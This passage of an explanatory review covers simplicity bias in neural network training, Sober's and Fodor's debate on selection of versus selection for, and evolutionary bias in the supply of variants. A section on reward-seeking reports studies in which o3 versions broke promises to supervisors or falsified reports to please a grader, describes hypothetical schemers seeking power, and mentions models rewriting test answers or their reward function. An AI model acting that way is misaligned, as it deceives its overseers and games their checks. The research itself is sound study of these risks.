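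Suppose the same agent then trains on a black cross. The cross shape already supplies 4 of the 5 points, so black ends up contributing only 0.2, compared with 1 if the agent had trained on the black cross from the start. In the real agents, too, a feature that both objects shared became stronger and left less to learn about the new feature, and preferences from the first stage persisted after the second.

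The full model, fitted only to agents trained in one stage, also predicted the choices of agents trained in two. However, Brown and Young estimated salience from the agents' choices, so their estimates do not independently measure which feature is simpler. They also used a single network design and trained each agent from only one random start.

### Pleasing the grader or doing what was intended

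Companies also train language models with reinforcement learning, using an automatic *grader* to score the answers. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that tries to satisfy the grader behaves exactly like one that tries to do what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tried to distinguish the two in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during training, before any safety training.

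They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and company leaders who wanted honesty. For the other, the documents reversed the two preferences. They then tested each copy on a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
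|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. As training went on, the models also sided with the grader more and more often on 14 sets of coding tests about harmless style choices, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, reports the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

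These measurements show a growing sensitivity to what the grader supposedly rewards, but they do not show that simplicity produced it. We also do not know whether the two goals earned exactly the same reward in training. Wherever the grader rewarded something the developers did not want, following the grader would have earned more reward, which could explain the sensitivity without a bias toward simplicity.

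*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), a list of questions from the same research project, adds that the results cannot show whether a model pleases the grader for its own sake or as a means to something else. The invented documents might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, December 2025) proposes a general way to think about ties between goals that earn the same reward. It describes an AI system as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, computations that affect what the system does. A pattern's influence is how much the system's actions depend on it. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns that cause rewarded actions.

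They call a pattern a motivation if it favours actions that it predicts will lead to a particular result. This describes behaviour and does not require the network to contain a separate part for beliefs or desires. A motivation is *fit* if the actions it favours cause it to keep its influence when people use the system.

Their example is a coding system that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from another model. Several very different motivations could be equally fit:

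- A *fitness-seeker* pursues reward, or something closely tied to keeping its influence, for its own sake.
- A *schemer* pursues reward because it needs influence later for some other goal, such as long-term power.
- A *kludge* is a mixture of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the scoring model, that together produce the most rewarded behaviour.

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "implicit priors" for everything apart from rewarded behaviour that makes one motivation more likely than another. They roughly compare the whole process to Bayesian inference, which can be written for two motivations A and B as

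odds of A over B after training = odds before × (fitness of A / fitness of B)

If both are equally fit, the last factor is 1 and training leaves the odds unchanged. The implicit priors then determine the outcome. In Mingard and colleagues' account of networks that all fit the data, the abundance of each function determines the outcome in the same way.

But they think priors can do more than break ties. Training is never thorough enough to find the most rewarded behaviour in every situation, and many current models probably never try some tricks that would earn more reward. A less fit motivation could therefore survive if pretraining had made it common enough.

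One prior is simplicity. A single goal that applies everywhere might need fewer parameters than a separate rule for each situation, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), a follow-up from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a schemer also needs extra reasoning, such as "seek reward only while it serves my real goal". If training never exercises the condition about its real goal, the network might lose that condition and become a fitness-seeker.

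The follow-up also describes an exact tie. One possible agent cares about the reward for a whole episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. Another cares only about the return on its current action:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1, every action's return equals the reward for the episode, so both agents behave identically.

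All of this is conjecture about future systems. Mallen and Shlegeris offer a causal diagram and arguments, but they do not measure how common any motivation is. "Implicit prior" is also a catch-all term, so attributing the outcome of a tie to a prior explains little until somebody measures that prior. Researchers have methods for measuring how simple colour or shape is for a network, but those methods would first have to work for something as abstract as a motivation.

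### Arguments from counting and speed

Another proposed prior comes from counting possible goals. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, but few goals would make a system a fitness-seeker. If training is equally likely to produce each of these goals, it will usually produce a schemer.

The argument depends on that condition. Suppose a million possible goals would make a system a schemer and only ten would make it a fitness-seeker. If training were a million times as likely to produce each fitness-seeking goal as each scheming goal, fitness-seekers would still be ten times as common. Counting possible goals therefore doesn't show which kind of system is more likely unless we also know how likely the network and its training are to produce each goal.

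Mingard and colleagues measured such probabilities for functions of seven-bit strings and found that they changed greatly with the spread of the random weights. There is no comparable measurement for the goals of a language model, and reinforcement learning starts from the model's pretrained weights rather than random ones.

Mallen and Shlegeris also suggest that reinforcement learning may favour quick ways of deciding. A fitness-seeker can skip reasoning about why reward will be useful later, and a kludge of fixed habits may be quicker still. One objection is that slowness can matter only by reducing reward, which would make speed part of what training selects for, not one of the priors.

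Many forms of speed do affect reward. In Brown and Young's mazes, each step subtracts 0.1 points and reaching the goal adds 1, so ten extra steps cancel the reward for reaching it. A penalty on long answers has the same effect in a language model. Under such rules, two policies that differ only in speed do not earn the same reward. But some limits on speed do not involve reward. A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence before producing each word. It cannot complete a line of reasoning that needs more operations in that time, however much reward the result would earn.

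How easy a method is to carry out can also affect how much reward it earns. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) analyses a mathematical model of fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a language model reasons in steps, and proves that standard methods favour easy chains of reasoning over hard ones. At the point where the two chains diverge, the easy next step has a larger *advantage*, which is the amount by which the average reward after taking that step exceeds the model's overall average from that point. Training therefore strengthens the easy step, and the fine-tuned model then fails on questions that only a hard chain can answer. So the training signal can favour an easy method over a hard one even when both would reach the right answer if carried out correctly. Someone who looked only at the final scores might wrongly attribute the result to a prior.

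### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes an agent but does not automatically become the agent's goal. He was disputing the view, often repeated, that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In the policy-gradient rule, reward is a number that multiplies a change to the weights. It strengthens whatever computations led to the action, and those computations need not concern reward. For example, if an agent gets reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its ability to recognise rubbish and pick it up.

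The CoinRun agent fits this description, since it ran past the coin, its only source of reward. Google DeepMind (2022) describes an even clearer case. An agent that was supposed to visit coloured spheres in the right order had learned to follow another agent that knew the order. When the researchers replaced that guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and lost points, even though it could observe the negative reward.

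*When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, includes an argument that training can produce a policy that does pursue reward. For example, a game might have two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding lever might occasionally change. A network with memory might learn to switch levers after five failures in a row, if a change is likely enough by then. It would then be tracking its reward and acting to increase it, even though the training rule contains no model of the game.

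Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, kept the main claim but withdrew one argument for it. He had thought that agents would form other goals before they could learn what reward was. Language models already learn about reward in pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen reasoning about it from the start. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

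He also distinguishes seeking reward itself from finding unintended ways to complete a task, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. Current models often find such workarounds. As evidence that they rarely seek reward itself, he cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which a model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

Højmark and colleagues' later results weaken the prediction somewhat, because their late version of o3 changed its behaviour based on what it had learned about the grader. But they define reward-seeking more broadly than Turner does. Their definition covers any model whose behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards, including one that would never tamper with the reward.

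If Turner is right about how reward works, we cannot infer what a policy will pursue from the fact that training raises reward. The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for touching the coin, yet it learned to run right. Unlike the loss for the cow and camel photographs, which referred to neither the animal nor the ground, the CoinRun rule referred to the coin and would have rewarded touching it anywhere in the level. But during training the coin was always at the right end, so the agent was never updated on a reward for touching it elsewhere.

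## Selection of a feature and selection for a feature

The CoinRun agent earned its reward by touching coins, but it learned to run right. Philosophers of biology draw a similar distinction between selection of features, which covers everything a process preserves, and selection for features, which covers only the properties that cause the process to preserve them. This distinction helps describe what training did when it produced a network that uses colour and not shape.

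### Sober's sorting toy

Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, introduced "selection of" and "selection for" in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*, using a child's toy as his example. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) describes the toy as a closed cylinder containing a stack of discs whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. The cylinder also holds large red balls, medium yellow balls and small green balls. If someone gathers all the balls at the top and shakes the toy, the red balls stay there, the yellow ones stop halfway, and the green ones reach the bottom.

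Every ball at the bottom is both small and green, so there was selection *of* small balls and *of* green balls. But there was selection *for* smallness only, because the balls got through the holes by being small. A small red ball would also have reached the bottom, but a large green one would not.

In biology, similarly, there is selection for a trait if it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. According to Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, selection of a trait requires only that organisms with the trait do better on average than those without it, for whatever reason. Experiments can separate the two. If an animal's heart pumped silently, the animal would do as well as before, but if the heart thumped without pumping, the animal would die. Similarly, when two genes always occur together, geneticists disable one, then the other, then both, and compare how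 well the organisms do.

Critics objected that the toy could equally be a device for selecting large balls, if its owner wanted the ones that stay on top. Sober agreed that he had simply stipulated that reaching the bottom counts as success. Under either stipulation, the toy sorts by size, not by colour. In training, the update rule defines success as a lower loss.

### Applying the terms to training

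Sober's definitions concern populations, but training usually changes a single network. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still counts stochastic gradient descent as a form of selection, in which the weights vary and fitness is the negative of the loss. On this view, training selects for a response to a feature if it strengthens the response because the response lowers the loss.

The distinction is easy to apply in some cases. A network that tells cows from camels by the ground they stand on also labels a cow on a beach "camel". Training preserved both the use of the ground and the mistake, since no network could have the first without the second. But the mistake never lowered the loss, because the training photographs included no cows on beaches. Training selected for using the ground, and the mistake came with it, as a heart's noise comes with its pumping.

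Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who criticised Sober's use of the toy, pointed out that it involves no competition, since it would sort a single ball in the same way. A single network does involve competition, because its weights compete to reduce the same error. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) describes such competition among neurons. Those that happen to start out better aligned with a useful input get larger updates, and the error they remove can no longer strengthen the others.

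### Fodor's argument from coextensive traits

In 2008, Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, argued that natural selection cannot support the distinction between selection of and selection for. His argument has five premises:

1. Explaining traits by natural selection requires the idea of selection *for* a trait.
2. If two traits always occur together, the difference between selection for one and selection for the other depends on what would have happened if they had come apart.
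3. Only two things could settle what would have happened: the intentions of an agent doing the selecting, or laws about which traits win.
4. Natural selection is not an agent and has no intentions.
5. There are probably no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends so heavily on circumstances.

He concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why organisms have the traits they do.

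Fodor illustrated the role of intentions with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for market. She selects for a high price, even if the zinnias that fetch the best prices always have the most elaborate roots. If the highest-priced flowers had short roots instead, she would breed those, because she wants the money. Natural selection has no intentions. Fodor also saw no general law about whether it is better to be large or small, since each helps some animals.

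Sober replied that biologists do have general rules, as long as the rules specify the circumstances. For example, if males outnumber females in a randomly mating population where sons and daughters require equal resources to raise, there will be selection for producing daughters.

Fodor's third premise fails for neural network training, whether or not it holds for biology. He granted in a note that the structure of Sober's toy determines what it sorts for, without any intentions or laws of selection. Training has an equally definite structure. Given the starting weights, the data, the order of the examples and the update rule, we can calculate what would have happened if colour and shape had not gone together.

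Another part of Fodor's argument applies better to neural networks. In a 2007 letter to the London Review of Books, *Why Pigs Don't Have Wings*, he explained that he was asking how selection itself could distinguish two coextensive traits, not how scientists can find out which one mattered. A scientist might use mountain hares to work out why polar bears are white, but the hares played no part in making the bears white. Similarly, testing a network on a photograph of a cow on sand can reveal which feature it uses, but the photograph had no effect on training if it was not in the training data.

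Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini developed this point in replies to critics of their book *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). They accepted that there is a fact about which trait causes success and that experiments can discover it. But they claimed that selection responds only to the correlation between traits and success, and that coextensive traits correlate equally with it.

In training, this is true of a perfectly symmetrical tie but not of every tie. In the two-weight network, equally strong features give both weights the same slope. A vivid ground, however, gives its weight twice the slope of the shape weight, even though the features still agree on every photograph. Gradient descent can treat coextensive features differently because it responds to the size of a feature's signal as well as its correlation with the label.

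Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also rejected Sober's definition. They argued that if "there was selection for pumping" just *means* that pumping caused success, then pumping's success cannot explain why there was selection for it. Sober accepted that these are not two separate facts, but did not regard this as a defect. For a network, we need to explain why a weight has its present value. Part of the explanation is that the response it controls lowered the loss at earlier steps, and this connection is not true by definition.

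### Two kinds of coextension

In the toy, a single object has both coextensive properties. A polar bear's thick coat is likewise both warm and heavy. A bear with a warm, light coat would still have done well, and one with a heavy coat that let out heat would not, so there was selection for warmth.

Fodor's example of frogs and flies differs in that the coextensive properties belong to the prey. Where frogs live, nearly every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. A frog has one mechanism for snapping at prey, and philosophers disagree about whether it evolved to detect flies, food or moving dots.

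Artiga (2011) argues in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* that Sober's test cannot settle this, because all of these properties made a difference. Frogs would not have caught flies that did not look like dark moving dots, and catching the dots would not have helped the frogs if the dots had not been food. In the toy, by contrast, the colour of the balls made no difference.

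Tied colour and shape are also properties of the environment, in this case the training photographs, where they always occur together. But a network doesn't have to respond to both. A network that tells cows from camels using only shape has different weights from one that uses only the ground, and the two give different answers for a cow on sand.

In the usual frog example, people disagree about how to describe one mechanism, whereas a network that uses colour and one that uses shape have different mechanisms. A closer comparison would be two frogs, one that finds flies by sight and another that finds them by their buzzing. Both catch the same flies with different sense organs, but only the second would miss a silent fly. The correct label corresponds to the food, which a network can reach through either colour or shape.

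Shape is therefore not a free rider in a network that uses only colour. A heart that pumps also thumps, but a network can respond to colour without containing a response to shape. The response to shape may never have formed, just as networks trained on pictures that join a digit to a vehicle seem not to form a response to the vehicle. If so, training produced a response to colour where it could have produced one to shape, rather than preserving both because one was useful.

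### What lowered the loss, and why colour did it

Christie, Brusse and colleagues, in *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, distinguish two questions that philosophers often treat as one: in what circumstances a trait made its bearers fitter than their rivals, and why the trait evolved. The answers may differ. In a small population, for instance, a slightly helpful trait can spread mainly by luck, in which case its benefit explains little about why it is now common.

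The same distinction applies to a trained network. It separates the question of what in the network lowered the loss from the question of why training produced a response to colour instead of shape.

Researchers can answer the first question by intervening, much as geneticists do when they disable genes. When the ground is vivid, the loss is the squared gap and both weights start at zero, training ends with a shape weight of 0.2 and a ground weight of 0.4. The table shows the results on the training photographs after resetting either weight, or both, to zero.

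| Weights set to zero | Output for a cow on grass | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shape | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Ground | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| Both | 0 | 1 |

Removing the network's response to the ground raises the loss 16 times as much as removing its response to shape. After either change, the output for a cow stays positive, so the network still labels every training photograph correctly and accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

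This test shows what keeps the loss low in the finished network, which may differ from what lowered it earlier in training. Biologists face the same difficulty with traits that evolved long ago. Researchers can save a network's weights at many points during training and repeat the test on each set. In this example the result would be similar throughout, because the ground weight is always twice the shape weight.

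None of this explains why training favoured the ground. The intervention compares the network with one that has lost a response and gained nothing in its place. To find out why the network uses the ground *instead of shape*, we have to compare it with a network that uses shape.

### Three tests of "training selected for colour"

By Sober's 2008 definition, selection for a trait means that the trait causes organisms to do better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. Training may therefore have selected for colour relative to using neither feature, but not relative to using shape.

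This happens in an exact tie, such as the one between shape and vivid ground with the squared gap. Using the ground scored better than using nothing but no better than using shape, so a better final score cannot explain why the ground came to dominate. The ground dominated because its weight had a steeper slope, which made it easier to learn.

*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) offers a similar explanation for the results of an experiment with a simple pattern and a more abstract cue made of symbols. When both cues were equally present, the network favoured the simple one. Learned on their own, the symbols took by far the most passes through the data. The paper suggests that the two solutions had equally low loss and that training reached the one that took fewer steps. When the researchers added false examples of the simple cue, so that it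 predicted the label less well, the network used the symbols too.

Now suppose that the features match in accuracy but not in loss. With the log-loss, putting weight on the vivid ground gives a lower loss than putting the same weight on shape. This difference provides a real basis for claiming that training selected for the ground over shape.

But a better score does not show that the score caused the preference. Suppose a designer gives the ground weight a learning rate one-sixteenth of the shape weight's. The ground still has twice the slope, so its weight moves one-eighth as far as the shape weight at each step. If both weights start at zero, they stay in a ratio of 8 to 1 in favour of shape, and the network labels a cow on sand "cow". The network mostly uses shape, even though the ground would still give a lower loss for weights of the same size. So an unequal loss makes selection for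 colour over shape possible, but researchers would need further tests to show that it occurred.

The third test swaps which feature is easier. It keeps the squared gap, the labels and the starting weights the same, but makes the animals' shapes bold and the ground faint, so shape has values of +2 and −2 and the ground +1 and −1. The features are still exactly tied, because either can bring the loss to zero.

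| | Vivid ground | Bold shape |
|---|---|---|
| Final shape weight | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Final ground weight | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Output for a cow on sand | 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| Label | camel | cow |

Swapping which feature is easier makes the network switch from the ground to shape. This shows that the training process selects for ease and not colour. The same kind of evidence shows what Sober's toy sorts for. If we painted the small balls red and the large ones green, the red balls would fall to the bottom, because the toy sorts by size.

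Shah and colleagues' slab experiments and Hermann and colleagues' pictures of circles and squares support the same conclusion, since in both, reliance on a feature depended on how easy it was compared with the alternatives. Neither experiment swaps how easy colour and shape are, which would be hard to do in photographs without also changing the loss.

### What the swap test can and cannot establish

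Philosophers have used a similar test on the frog, asking what it would have evolved to detect if flies had not been food. Artiga objects that this test makes what a frog detects today depend, implausibly, on how hard it would have been to catch something else. If flies lacked a protein that frogs need, frogs might have evolved to catch another animal that had it. But if the other animals were poisonous or too fast, frogs might have kept eating flies and adapted to different proteins.

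The objection would succeed against anyone who used the swap test to find out what an existing network responds to. Interventions on the inputs or weights of the network trained on vivid ground show that it relies on the ground, and this is true whatever would have happened with different pictures. The swap test is for explaining why training produced this response rather than another, and how hard the alternative would have been to learn is directly relevant to that.

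Taken too far, the test would also produce the same result for every network. Suppose we changed the labels so that size predicted them but colour and shape no longer did. Training would then favour size. These cases have only one thing in common, which is that the response lowers the loss, so we might conclude that training only ever selects for low loss. Artiga reports a parallel argument by Goode and Griffiths (1995), who pointed out that this reasoning would make every frog's mechanism a detector of "fitness-enhancing things".

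Goode and Griffiths replied that the general description and the specific one do not compete. A bear's coat improves its fitness *by* being warm, so there can be selection for both. Artiga disagrees with their explanation of why, since a coat could be warm without improving fitness, as in a hot climate. But their reply is still useful for describing training. A response to colour lowers the loss by predicting the label, so "training selected for low loss" does not contradict "training selected for using colour". Using colour does compete with using shape, because each removes error that the other could have removed.

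### Whether a steeper gradient counts as selection for

The remaining disagreement is over whether training can select for ease of learning. When the features were exactly equally predictive, the ground's steeper slope caused the network to rely on the ground. "Selection for" is a causal idea, so it is unclear why this cause should not count.

The case for counting it is stronger than the equal final scores suggest, because the features are tied only once training has finished. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step raises the shape weight to 0.02 and the ground weight to 0.04. On its own, the change in the shape weight would lower the loss by about 0.04, while the change in the ground weight would lower it by about 0.15, almost four times as much. Training acts on the slopes at each step rather than comparing finished networks, and those slopes differ because of the data and the loss.

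*Features have life history* (2026) proposes that early in training the data select among a network's internal units, favouring those that respond in many contexts because they accumulate more gradient signal. It reports that this early period, about the first 1% of training, appears to fix most of what the units respond to, and that later training mainly adjusts how they affect the output.

A critic could answer that if every cause of the outcome counted, the starting weights would count too. The symmetrical network comes to rely on shape if it starts at (0.8, 0), but it would be strange to say that training had selected for shape. Defenders of the gradient view could reasonably reply that the starting weights were there before any data, whereas the slope measures how the loss on the data responds to a change in a weight. That makes a steep slope more like an advantage in a particular environment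 than like luck.

The argument for counting only the score starts from the point that equal responses to shape and ground are equally useful. We can raise the output for cows by 0.02 and lower it by the same amount for camels by adding either 0.02 to the shape weight or 0.01 to the ground weight. Either change lowers the loss from 1 to about 0.96. The response to the ground reduced the loss more at the first step only because the update rule made it four times as large as the response to shape.

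Changing the learning rates confirms this. If the ground weight again learns at one-sixteenth of the rate, training on the exact tie ends at 0.8 for shape and 0.1 for the ground. The photographs and the loss for every possible pair of weights are unchanged, but the network now relies mainly on shape. Since we can reverse the difference in reliance without changing any network's score, it is hard to describe that difference as one network winning by its score.

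Someone who counts gradients as selection could treat the learning rates as part of the environment, just as the climate helps to determine whether a thick coat is an advantage. Sober's definition allows this if success means that training strengthens a response. But training would then select for a rapid reduction in loss, and would favour the ground only while it provided one. If success instead means reaching a lower loss than the alternative, training did not select for the ground over shape in the exact tie. Training does not select for colour as such on either reading.

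The view that counts only the score describes the exact tie more informatively, because it separates how useful a response is from how much of it the update rule produces. Calling both "selection" would hide this difference, which the learning-rate example shows.

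## Biased supply of variants and selection among them

Evolutionary biologists also distinguish how useful a variant is from how readily it arises. Mutations, random changes in an organism's genes, introduce new variants, and selection affects which ones spread. According to *Constructive neutral evolution*, either step can be biased.

Stoltzfus (2018), in *Understanding bias in the introduction of variation as an evolutionary cause*, compares evolution to a blind robot climbing a mountain. The robot reaches out at random for a hold and is more likely to shift its weight onto a higher one, so it climbs. If its left limbs are longer, it finds more holds on that side and climbs up and to the left. On a smooth hill it still reaches the summit by a curved route, but on rugged ground it tends to get stuck on a peak to the left.

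Stoltzfus tested this idea in simulated populations that could improve through either of two mutations. One had twice the benefit, but the other arose more often. If mutations are rare, each one either dies out or becomes *fixed*, meaning that it spreads to the whole population, before the next arrives. A mutation with a small benefit s has a chance of about 2s of becoming fixed, so the odds that mutation 2 wins are

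odds of 2 over 1 = (u₂ / u₁) × (s₂ / s₁)

Here u is how often each mutation arises. If mutation 2 arises 16 times as often as mutation 1 but has half the benefit, the odds are 8 to 1 that it wins. Varying the strength of selection 200-fold, with the ratio of benefits fixed, did not change these odds.

When each variant made up even 0.5% of the population at the start, the fitter one nearly always won, and the bias in supply had essentially no effect. Stoltzfus compares this to a buffet with five apple pies and one cherry pie, where anyone who prefers cherry takes it. Evolution from new mutations is more like a sushi conveyor on which salmon passes five times as often as tuna. A customer who prefers tuna may still eat more salmon, because the two dishes never appear side by side.

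### The arrival of the frequent

Many genotypes (genetic sequences) can produce the same phenotype (the resulting form or trait). In *The arrival of the frequent*, Schaper and Louis (2014) studied the consequences in RNA, a molecule whose sequence, made up of four kinds of chemical letters, determines how it folds. The about 1.1 × 10^12 possible sequences of 20 letters fold into only 11,219 shapes, and most of the sequences fold into a small share of those shapes.

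In simulated populations that started with one common shape, the time another shape took to appear was roughly inversely proportional to the chance that a mutation would produce it. The most frequent shapes typically appeared within about 1,000 generations. After two billion generations, more than 42% of the shapes that a single mutation could produce from sequences with the starting shape had still not appeared.

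In a test with 12-letter sequences, a population of 1,000 could evolve either of two shapes that were fitter than its current one. A mutation produced one with probability 0.067 and the other with 0.0015, so the first arose about 45 times as often. The common shape was much more likely to become fixed, even when the rarer one was much fitter. No single mutation led from one to the other, so a population that had settled on the common shape could not easily move to the fitter one. Schaper and Louis call this the "arrival of the frequent".

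They distinguish the arrival of the frequent from an effect called survival of the flattest. A shape that many sequences produce is usually less vulnerable to mutation, so its carriers have fewer defective offspring. This helps a shape that already exists, and it matters mainly when mutation rates are high. The arrival of the frequent occurs because the fitter shape appears too late or not at all.

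### Why frequent forms are often simple

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) explain in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs* why the frequent forms are often simple. They derived the upper limit on probability that Mingard and colleagues later used for random neural networks. If we know the rule that turns inputs into outputs, we can list every output with its probability and give the common ones short codes, so an output with no short description cannot be common. For example, an output that one in every 1,024 inputs produces needs a code of only about 11 bits.

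The argument requires the rule to be simple, because a complicated rule could already contain the details of a complicated output and so give that output a short code. The rule must also be nonlinear, with many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs. Dingle and colleagues tested the prediction on several systems.

| System | Share of outputs that half the inputs produce | Were the frequent outputs simple? |
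|---|---|---|
| Folding of 55-letter RNA | under 0.1% | yes |
| Equations for a daily biological clock | 2% | yes |
| Model of financial trading | 0.6% | yes |
| Rules for drawing plant shapes | 3% | yes |
| Random 32 × 32 matrix | under 0.1% | no |

The last system multiplies a string of bits by a table of random +1s and −1s and keeps only the signs, much like a layer of a simple neural network. It favoured some outputs as strongly as RNA did, but the favoured outputs were no simpler than the rest. When the researchers built the table by repeatedly shifting one simple row, the bias towards simple outputs appeared. Whether an uneven supply favours simple forms therefore depends on the rules that generate them.

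### Symmetric proteins and Dawkins's drawings

Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to protein complexes, which are groups of proteins that join together in cells, in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*. They analysed 34,287 complexes and found that, among those with six units, the most frequent were highly symmetric and needed few kinds of contact surface.

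They simulated the evolution of square tiles that stick together to test whether symmetry has to be useful to become common. All 13,079,255 possible shapes made of 16 tiles had the same, maximum fitness. The 17 most symmetric made up about 30% of the shapes that became fixed, roughly 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles but not why they were symmetric, because asymmetric 16-tile shapes were just as fit. The frequencies of the shapes also closely matched those produced by drawing genotypes at random, without selection.

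The results for natural RNA were similar. About three million shapes are possible for 30-letter RNA, but a database of natural molecules contained only 17,603 of them, and these were much more likely to be simple. Shapes that random sequences produced more often also occurred more often in the database, with a correlation of 0.71.

*Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* (Martin, Camargo and Louis, 2024) studied biomorphs, the branching line drawings that Richard Dawkins used to illustrate the power of selection. Some simple drawings came from about 100,000 genotypes each, while about nine million of the roughly ten million drawings came from only two genotypes each. In simulations, a frequent drawing could become fixed before a fitter but rarer one. However, most of the drawings Dawkins discussed are complex and probably come from very few genotypes. If all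 the relevant forms are equally rare, the supply of variants does not favour any of them.

### Whether selection explains the patterns instead

Symmetric proteins may be common because symmetry is useful. *Exploring protein symmetry at the RCSB Protein Data Bank* describes rings, containers and channels suited to particular jobs, and cites Crick and Watson's 1956 prediction that cubic symmetry would suit the shells of spherical viruses. The tile simulation shows that a biased supply of variants could produce widespread symmetry without any such advantage, but it does not rule out a role for usefulness in real proteins.

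*Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) accepts that asymmetry can be useful, for example in brains. It predicts that early forms should be simpler than later ones, because evolution had less time to find rare variants, and that random mutations should tend to make structures simpler. Both predictions could turn out false, so the supply explanation does more than redescribe the pattern.

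Svensson and Berger (2019) raise a broader objection in *The Role of Mutation Bias in Adaptive Evolution*. They find little support for biased mutation as an independent force directing adaptation. They accept that it can interact with selection in small populations with little existing variation, but they consider this consistent with standard theory.

The view that mutation is too weak to direct evolution goes back to R. A. Fisher and J. B. S. Haldane, two founders of population genetics. They calculated that a harmful variant stays at a frequency of about u/s, where s is now its disadvantage. A variant that arises once in 100,000 births and has a 1% disadvantage stays at about 0.1% of the population. Stoltzfus replies that this calculation concerns mutation pushing against selection and does not address which of several beneficial variants arises first.

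In *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, Cano, Couce and colleagues make the same reply to a later version of the objection. They write that "selection discerns only among realized options, not hypothetical ones," and deny that the effect requires small populations, weak selection or high mutation rates.

They cite an experiment that exposed three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each prone to different mutations, to increasing doses of an antibiotic. Each strain became resistant through the mutations it was prone to. They also describe two mutations that make leukaemia resistant to the drug imatinib. The one more common in patients gives less resistance but arises more often.

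In *Mutational Biases Influence Parallel Adaptation*, Stoltzfus and McCandlish (2017) looked for the effect in adaptations that had evolved more than once. They compared transitions, which are DNA changes that arise relatively often, with the rarer transversions. Stoltzfus reports that transitions were four to seven times as common as expected without mutation bias in laboratory cases, and two to three times as common in natural ones.

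These results are good evidence that the supply of variants can affect adaptation. How often it does so in nature is less clear, because that depends on how much useful variation populations already contain. Johnston and colleagues say their arguments may not hold for traits that many genes influence. *Molecular adaptation reflects taxon-specific mutational biases* (Gitschlag, Stoltzfus and McCandlish, 2025) notes that earlier studies did not establish how strongly and how broadly a group's own mutational tendencies shape its evolution.

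### Where training resembles biased supply

Guess and Check draws random weights until some fit the data, which completely separates supply from selection. The ground rule and the shape rule both fit every photograph of cows and camels, so the check does not change their relative proportions, just as selection did not favor any of the 16-tile shapes over the others.

Johnston and colleagues extend the comparison to stochastic gradient descent, citing evidence that the functions most common among random networks appear with similar probability after training. The abundance of simple functions therefore looks like a biased supply of variants. But different mechanisms can produce similar outcomes, and Mingard found that the probabilities stop matching when networks begin to learn new internal features.

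### Where gradient descent differs

A mutation arises whether or not it would help the organism. Gradient descent, by contrast, calculates each step from the slope of the loss, so the step already reflects which changes would reduce it. The closest biological equivalent would be a directed mutation, one that arises because the organism needs it. Svensson and Berger argue that selection can make mutations look directed when they are not.

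| | Evolution from new mutations | Guess and Check | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of a change | random mutation | random draw of all the weights | slope of the loss |
| Depends on whether the change would help | no | no | yes |
| Test after the change | survival and reproduction | fit to the training data | none |
| What settles an exact tie | how often each form arises, and chance | how common each rule is, and chance | starting weights, slopes and learning rates |

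Ordinary gradient descent keeps every step, and at no point compares a network that uses the ground with one that uses shape. In the two-weight network with the squared gap, we can still separate the influences on each step. The slope for each weight is −2 times the remaining error, times the size of that weight's feature. The error depends on the labels and is the same for both weights. The size of the feature determines how far a change in the weight moves the output, so it belongs to the rule that turns weights into outputs, much as folding turns sequences into shapes. If both weights start at zero, the result is

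ground's share of the output / shape's share = (η_ground / η_shape) × (x_ground / x_shape)²

Here η is each weight's learning rate and x is the size of its feature. Size counts twice because a larger feature makes its weight grow faster and makes each unit of weight add more to the output. The formula gives the vivid ground a larger share when the learning rates are equal and a smaller share when its rate is one-sixteenth of shape's, matching both earlier results.

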